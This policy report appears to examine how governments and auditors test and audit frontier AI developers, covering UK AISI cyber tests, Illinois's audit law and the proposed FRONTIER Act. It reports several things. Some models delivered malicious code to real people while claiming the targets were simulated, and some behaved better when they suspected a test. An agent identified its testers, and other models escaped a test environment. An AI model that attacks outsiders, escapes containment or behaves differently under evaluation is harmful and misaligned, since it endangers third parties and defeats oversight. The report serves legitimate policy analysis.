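Private testers have caused similar incidents. All four of Anthropic's cases took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. AISI, by contrast, granted access deliberately, but both testers put people outside the evaluations at risk.

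AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. A law requiring developers to submit to outside tests would need to impose similar precautions on the testers, because a developer's own safeguards may be switched off during testing.

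### Models that recognise a test

Sealing off a test protects outsiders but can make it look less real. A model that detects the simulation might take risks it would avoid in the real world, so the test would exaggerate the danger. The test could also understate the danger if the model detects that it is being checked and behaves unusually well.

AISI examined both problems by testing eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also checked the models' written reasoning for statements that the simulator had made up the results of the models' actions.

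| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually stated that the results were fake, and it might have behaved better if it had believed they were real. But its attacks broke the rules of the exercise, and Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while stating that the person was simulated. OpenAI has also found models claiming to be in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has said that nothing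 is real.

The newer Claude models scored low, possibly because they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs. In the replays of the July incident, suspecting a test generally led models not to attack.

This could distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and in 1% of those they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 2% of tests, so evaluators see it misbehave almost 20% of the time. The newer one recognises 90% of tests, so they see it misbehave about 3% of the time. The newer model looks far safer, even though both would misbehave equally often in real use.

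XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. The models' stated reasons give some support to Anthropic's explanation. When the newer Claude models held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. However, a model that recognised an ethics test might well give ethical reasons too.

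GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because its responses mainly cited practical obstacles too, and a more capable successor might overcome them.

Different tests can also give very different figures for the same model. In an Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to Ticong. AISI recorded malicious deliveries by Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% of runs. The tests measured different things in different scenarios, so the figures do not contradict each other, but a regulator's view of the model could vary greatly depending on which one it relied on.

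An evaluator who cannot read a model's reasoning will find it harder to tell whether the model recognised the test. AISI could read the full reasoning of all eight models, but even this may not reveal every case. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model identified it as an alignment test in 45% of cases. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but the model may also have suspected a test without writing this in its reasoning.

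This problem affects company staff, hired evaluators and government testers. Government testers may be unable to stay anonymous. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent running inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of its research, although AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

### Federal testing in the United States

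AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access, findings and staff. Later that year, they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, they reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

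An executive order of June 2026 provides for a federal review of new frontier models, but participation is voluntary. A developer can therefore skip the review if it expects an embarrassing result or is in a hurry to launch. The models that are reviewed may not be typical, so even a long run of good results would be weak evidence about the models that developers did not submit.

At least one developer has accepted close federal involvement. Ticong reports that after a US government review, only selected American organisations could use Claude Mythos 5. The review may or may not have taken place under the order, but it suggests that a government's opinion can influence a release even when the government has no power to forbid it. A company has practical reasons to listen to its own government that may not apply to a foreign government.

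### What voluntary access costs

In September 2026, Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*; Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Kelly describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

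Anthropic's refusal came about a month after AISI disclosed Mythos 5's misconduct, but the timing does not prove retaliation. Anthropic had already paused some outside cyber tests. It had also limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, although Ticong points out that a similar restriction on Mythos 5 had not stopped AISI from testing that model.

AISI still had some access to the companies' models. On 28 September, it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, and by late October it had tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber classifiers off and their full reasoning visible. This almost certainly required the developers' help. But developers cannot use a test done after release to change a model's safeguards before the public starts using it.

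AISI doesn't depend on developers for fees, but it can lose access to their models. A tester that expects to be denied the next model after a harsh report has a reason to soften its wording, delay publication or avoid the most awkward tests. AISI does not seem to have done so, since its September and October reports were highly critical of models from both companies. A smaller institute, or one whose ministers were seeking investment from AI companies, might be less willing to risk losing access.

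AISI also relies on developers' products for its research. Järviniemi and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations and to classify the behaviour of every model, including Opus 5 itself. This was practical because people could not easily have read thousands of long transcripts, and there is no sign that it favoured Anthropic, but a flaw in Opus 5 could have affected both the tests and the grading. Using another developer's model as a second grader, or having people grade a sample, would help reveal such a flaw.

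AISI had a conflict of interest because it was investigating an incident that its own choices had helped cause. It worked closely with Anthropic, which had a different reason to play down the incident, and the two agreed on who could see the unredacted transcripts. Each published its own analysis, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR will be able to examine AISI's role in the incident as well as the model's.

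## The annual audit that Illinois will require of AI developers

Illinois will be the first American state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The published law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Unlike the British and American government testers, the auditors will have a legal right to see a developer's records. But they will work for the company they audit, as platform auditors do in the EU.

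### Which companies and risks the law covers

The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers". The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which both chambers passed, defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

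Each of these companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

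This definition is much narrower than systemic risk under the DSA, so an auditor won't have to judge whether a company has done enough to protect elections or fundamental rights. But near misses can fall outside it. Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project in July 2026, but AISI found no resulting harm. The incident would therefore probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state.

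### What the auditor has to check

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which mainly means whether it followed its own framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, the theft of unreleased models, and risks from using models inside the company. But the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are good enough, so it could pass the audit and still release a risky model. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, acknowledges this in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

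Vague promises are another problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example of a framework with the wording "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer could keep that promise without ever consulting an expert. The Act may encourage such vagueness, because Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break.

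The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A developer that had promised an outside test of every new model could drop the promise just before a launch, skip the test and explain the change a few weeks later. The auditor would probably have to accept this, although the public could see what had happened.

Section 10 also imposes duties that do not depend on the framework. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

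The ban on misleading statements could make the audit more useful than its critics expect. If a developer announced that its model gave novices no serious help with biological weapons, and its unpublished tests showed otherwise, the auditor could report a breach even if the framework was vague. To find the breach, the auditor would have to compare the announcement with the test results, a kind of check that few DSA auditors made systematically.

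The audit doesn't directly cover some important duties, such as protecting whistleblowers and reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, because they are in other sections of the Act.

### How the audit rules compare with the DSA's

| | DSA, Article 37 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The platform | The developer |
| Required expertise | Risk management and technical competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety |
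| Other ties to the client | No related services for 12 months before and after | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| Longest run with one client | Ten years | No limit |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned |
| Access | Data, premises and answers to questions | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Result | A conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
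| Missing conclusions | The auditor must explain them | Not mentioned |
| Reply to recommendations | Within one month | Not required |
| Publication | Within three months, with redactions | Within 30 days, with redactions |
| Regulator's copy | Complete | Redacted |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both laws let the company choose its auditor, but Illinois does less to limit the auditor's dependence on its client. The Act does not define "financial interest", which clearly includes owning shares in the developer but may not include a consulting contract. An Illinois auditor may therefore be able to sell the developer other services, and it can keep the client indefinitely. In the model of auditor incentives, this raises *F*, the future fees that an auditor could lose by being strict. The Act also does not provide for re-checking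 auditors' work or set a specific penalty for lenient auditors.

The Act requires some useful disclosures. The auditor must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The DSA also requires a declaration of interests and an account of methods, so Illinois goes only slightly further. Still, if a report mentioned only policies and meeting minutes, readers could tell that the auditor had not reviewed any test results.

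The auditor's access could cause more disputes. The Act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. To protect secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid it to copy, remove or take notes on documents. These precautions are reasonable, but an auditor without notes would struggle to compare hundreds of documents or to defend its findings if the developer disputed them.

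It is also unclear what would happen if a developer withheld documents, as X did from FTI. Illinois can fine a developer for not having an audit, but the Act's list of finable violations does not include obstructing an audit. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without proper access does not satisfy the Act, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

The standard of substantial compliance avoids one fault of the DSA, under which a single minor failure makes the overall opinion negative, but it gives the auditor more discretion. Suppose a developer's safety committee approved five models before release and a sixth a week after. One auditor might report the late approval as a material deviation, while another might leave it out and conclude that the developer had substantially complied.

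The text neither allows nor forbids an auditor to withhold a conclusion. The report must include "a description of whether" the developer substantially complied, which suggests the auditor must answer. But the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the standards for financial audits allow a disclaimer when the auditor cannot get enough evidence. An auditor could cite those standards if the developer withheld documents, or perhaps if the state was investigating. Gaps could also be harder to notice than under the DSA, because the Illinois auditor doesn't have to give a separate conclusion on each duty.

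NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The guidance could make clear that an open investigation does not justify withholding a conclusion, and could set a date for finishing each audit. The Act requires a developer to hire an auditor every year but gives no deadline for the report, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or later.

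Illinois officials will also see less than the European Commission does. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the state's copy as well as the public one, although they must describe and justify the redactions as far as protecting that information allows. They must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

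The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just meets the revenue threshold, a $3 million fine is about 0.6% of a year's revenue, and a thorough audit might cost more than the $1 million maximum for a first violation. A developer's reputation may therefore be a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

The Act also charges large developers a share of the state's costs of administering it. Unlike the DSA's supervisory fee, this charge has no cap based on income, so a loss-making developer would still have to pay. The state could use some of the money to have experts review the audits, although the Act does not require this.

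### How the bill changed

Several earlier American proposals for audits had failed. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it never became law. California legislators later removed an audit requirement from another bill, SB 53, according to *The Safe Harbor Trap* by nomadsvagabonds. New York dropped one from its own AI safety law after months of negotiations, which NYU Stern says the industry heavily influenced.

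The first version of Illinois's audit rule appeared in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May. It required audits from 2027 but set no conditions on who could perform them. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that even his next-door neighbour could qualify as an auditor, according to Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026).

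A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, added the rules on competence, financial interests and fees. It also let developers impose security protocols and moved the first audits to 2028. Schweikert reports that the changes followed requests and recommendations from the state agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who asked for which change.

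The same rewrite made it harder for an unqualified auditor to do the work, but it weakened the audit in other ways. The first version required the auditor to report any breach it identified, while the second required it to report only material deviations. The first version also gave the state access to a report from which the developer could remove only what federal law required, while the second made it easier for the developer to limit what the state learned.

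The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Curran became a co-sponsor.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The Illinois television station WAND reported that Anthropic welcomed the audit requirement after the House vote. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary wrote in the Daily Herald article *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that the state would no longer have to rely on companies' own claims of compliance. She described the law as "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and build support for a federal law.

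A few months earlier, in April 2026, the two companies had disagreed over another Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for mass casualties. OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. SB 315 does not let victims sue for violations of the Act, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged.

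Both companies had practical reasons to accept SB 315. Most of it resembles laws in California and New York. Developers already preparing for those laws will have little extra to do until the audits start, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. A large company may prefer that to conflicting state laws.

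Other technology groups, including TechNet, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the audits. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued on NetChoice's behalf that nobody had written auditing standards for frontier model safety or created a way to certify auditors, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines. She asked legislators to remove the requirement or at least commission a study first.

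The DSA audits suggest that this objection is partly right. Most of the first platform auditors were able to use ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, but their checks were often shallow. The Commission at least wrote detailed audit rules, whereas the Illinois Act does not direct any agency to do so. NYU Stern replies that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop methods and that the law will create demand for them.

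Some other objections do not apply to the final text. Bos criticised a definition of child safety risk and a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but the Act contains neither. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told senators that audits would be too expensive for startups. Under the Act, a startup would need an audit only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million.

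Some supporters of the bill worried that it required too little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that such modest requirements could either lead to stronger rules or become the long-term norm.

### Equivalent federal rules

A developer can comply with the Act by following federal rules that the state agency has recognised as equivalent. These rules must match or exceed the Illinois requirements for reporting critical safety incidents, and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. They must also require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. The first version of the bill did not include the audit condition, so federal rules without audits could have replaced the Illinois audit.

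A developer that chooses this route must declare its intention to the agency. If it then breaks the federal rules, it also violates the Illinois Act and could face a state lawsuit, even if the federal government takes no action.

The condition is stricter than the state's own audit in one respect, because the federal audits must cover incident reporting, which Illinois auditors do not have to check directly. The federal review of new models under the June 2026 executive order is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary. Latham & Watkins thinks a later federal framework could qualify if it included audits, incident reporting and risk assessments.

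## Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and in California law

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, seventeen days after Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law. The federal bill would probably override the Illinois law, but it would require a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

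### Which developers need which check

The bill would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would all have to publish a report with each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Whether they also need outside checks would depend on their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

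| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Large developers: revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Very large developers: revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending |
| Question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices adequate? |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
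| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A licensed IVO |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Not mentioned |
| What the government receives | A redacted report | The IVO's report, at the same time as the developer |

Very large developers would need both checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly be in this group.

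The bill covers only developers that pass both the revenue and the spending threshold. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would need neither check, however capable its models were. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants it to cover developers that pass either threshold. King also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

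The federal compliance audit would improve on the Illinois version in some ways. The auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would assess the developer's internal controls in detail. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, leaving developers less room for vague promises. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. But the federal auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its framework, while the Illinois auditor must also look for misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

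### What the IVO would judge

The main gap in a compliance audit is that it can pass a company whose framework leaves out an important test. An IVO would be expected to notice the missing test and call the framework inadequate. King compares the compliance audit to checking that a student has answered an essay question, and the IVO assessment to judging the argument, which takes far more work.

The IVO would also examine the company's governance and how it monitors and responds to risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and it could hire specialists for parts of the work. It could therefore combine an adequacy assessment with tests of the models, although the bill leaves the choice of methods to each IVO and the Under Secretary.

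To be adequate, a developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. The DSA and the Illinois Act give auditors no such test, but this one would be difficult to apply. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the developer passes. If another IVO estimates the chance at 3%, the expected loss is $150 billion and the developer fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability precisely enough to settle the disagreement.

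The test could also excuse careless developers. If the benefits already outweighed the risk, a developer might pass without adding a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. The Under Secretary could partly correct this by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

Each report would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the government its response and publish a redacted version of the report. If the IVO later found that a favourable conclusion no longer held, for example because a model had gained new abilities, it would have to report this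 within seven days.

The bill sets no fine for inadequate safeguards. It penalises a developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or submitting a misleading response. But a company could apparently receive a bad assessment, respond on time and carry on much as before. The Under Secretary's rules might require corrective action in some circumstances. Otherwise, unless the danger was imminent, the consequences would depend mostly on publicity.

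### The emergency power

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The order would lapse seven days after the Secretary's decision if that came before the 45-day limit. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding of imminent risk. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

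The Secretary's emergency power would go further in one respect than the European Commission's power to order interim measures under the AI Act. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, while the Secretary would need to find only that the risk was imminent. But the bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not use the emergency power to enforce changes that the IVO recommended for a serious but less urgent danger.

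A developer also would not need an IVO's approval before releasing a model. A rival bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Regulatory markets

King traces the idea of licensed verifiers to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed for AI in April 2023. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to meet them. Companies must hire one of these regulators. The approach is meant for fields where technology changes too quickly for officials to write detailed rules.

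The FRONTIER Act follows much of this plan. Congress would set the goal of acceptable risk, each IVO would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods were good enough for a licence. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill because competing IVOs could keep improving their methods and the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work failed in practice.

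Competition could produce better tests, since an IVO could win customers with a faster or more revealing method. But the customers are the developers, who might prefer the verifier that found the fewest problems. King argues that no developer would want an IVO that charged more or had a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That seems right, but a fast, inexpensive IVO is not necessarily strict, and a developer that values competence could still avoid a competent IVO that was likely to criticise it.

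### Whether losing a licence is enough of a threat

The bill has no rule against replacing a critical IVO, so a developer could switch as X did from FTI to BDO. Its main protection is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on grounds that include a misleading application, a loss of independence, failure to follow the approved methods, and methods that have become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified did not meet the standard for acceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

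This threat would be stronger for an IVO with more clients. Suppose each client is worth $20 million in future fees, and a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Being honest then costs the IVO $8 million on average. An IVO with five clients would lose $100 million in future fees if it lost its licence, so leniency would be unprofitable if the chance of being caught exceeded 8%. With only one client, it would lose $20 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 40%. Only a few developers would need an IVO, so many IVOs might have just one or two clients.

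Officials might also struggle to catch a lenient IVO. If its leniency left a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 95% chance that no catastrophe exposed the mistake within five years. Near misses, whistleblowers and reports by other IVOs could reveal some mistakes earlier. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. Such checks could work like the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat, and would be most useful if done by a different IVO.

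Such checks need staff and money, which the bill does little to provide. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary's office. The bill charges large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them, not of licensing IVOs or checking their work.

Officials might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence. If two IVOs served most of the market, closing one could leave several developers without a verifier. Smaller penalties would be easier to use, but the bill sets no fines for IVOs. It also protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This broad immunity removes another reason for IVOs to be careful, although without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt an IVO, and few organisations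 might enter the market.

The revocation rules could also make some IVOs too cautious. Since an IVO can keep its licence by showing that it warned of a problem, it might fill every report with long lists of possible weaknesses. The Under Secretary would then find it harder to recognise the serious ones.

The Under Secretary could fix some of these faults when writing the licensing rules, which must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding. The rules could ban fees that depend on the result and require both sides to explain a change of IVO. Assigning IVOs to developers would do more to prevent them from shopping for a lenient one, but it would probably require amending the bill, which makes developers responsible for retaining an IVO. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the IVO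 market and on how independent IVOs were, giving Congress a chance to notice if developers favoured lenient IVOs.

### Standards and a register in California

In California, SB 813 (2026) starts work on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 (2026) creates a register of AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 from 2025 would have gone further by giving developers some protection against lawsuits if a private body certified their models.

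That protection would have given developers a strong incentive to find a lenient certifier, because a certificate would have been valuable in court even if the tests behind it were weak. Standards that require every IVO to run the same minimum tests and explain its results in the same way would reduce what a developer gains by switching IVOs. Developers would still have some incentive to shop around, because each IVO would decide how to interpret ambiguous results.

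A register is a weaker check than a licence. The public can use it to see who offers audits and to more easily trace an auditor whose clients repeatedly have serious incidents. But registration does not prove that an auditor can test a frontier model unless the state checks this first. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to approve every part of an IVO's plan.

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, does not create demand for these services, because legislators removed its audit requirement before passing it. The state may still influence other governments. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Standards for IVOs could also be useful to the federal government, because the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary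 to consider existing best practices when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

### The fight over state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer draft by two of its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who released it for comment in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. The draft would have preempted (overridden) all state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI, according to the law firm Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

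A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption. The sponsors responded by limiting the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

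The shorter bill also drops the draft's provisions that would have given the federal testing centre CAISI a role in the IVO system and authorised $100 million a year for it. King thinks Congress should still invest heavily in CAISI, whose shared testing methods could help both IVOs and the officials who license them.

The narrower preemption still covers the Illinois audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 315 as a target, along with SB 53 and New York's AI safety law. The bill's wording is less clear. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a state could argue that duties it created before the federal law passed are not new.

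If the courts sided with the sponsors, some companies would no longer need an audit. For example, Illinois would cover a developer with $600 million in annual revenue but only $800 million in AI spending over three years, while the federal bill would not. California's two laws might survive, because a register places duties on auditors rather than developers, and standards for IVOs do not by themselves require developers to do anything.

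### The bill after the elections

House leaders referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it was still with them in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models during testing, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

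The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December. Bills that have not become law expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the Act in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). A new version could pass more easily, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

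### Who wants mandatory checks

OpenAI partially supports the FRONTIER Act, which is consistent with its support for SB 315 as a step towards a federal law. A federal standard would also suit its business by replacing several sets of state rules on the same subject.

Anthropic's chief executive wants stricter rules than the bill contains. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's. The law would also let the government block risky training, and it might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

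Embedded evaluators could notice problems that an IVO might miss between its reports, such as staff rushing a test before a launch. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, so a more distant IVO would still be useful. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is shaping the rules in its own favour, as Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In October, Sacks had made a more specific version of this charge about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover much smaller companies,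 but accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

The concern is reasonable, because an audit that costs a few million dollars is a small expense for Anthropic but could be a serious one for a startup. People who want more regulation also raise it. Karpf agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

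The charge is weaker against the FRONTIER Act. Its computing threshold is ten times as high as the one Sacks criticised, and a company must spend at least $1 billion on AI before it has to hire even a compliance auditor. Republican sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill affects only a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Capture seems more likely through the verifiers. King hopes that former engineers from the major AI companies will set up IVOs. These engineers would have valuable knowledge, but some might still own shares in their old employers or hope to return, which the licensing rules would need to address.

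Sacks also doubts that the danger justifies such a system. In a September interview with CBS News, he said that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to government approval.

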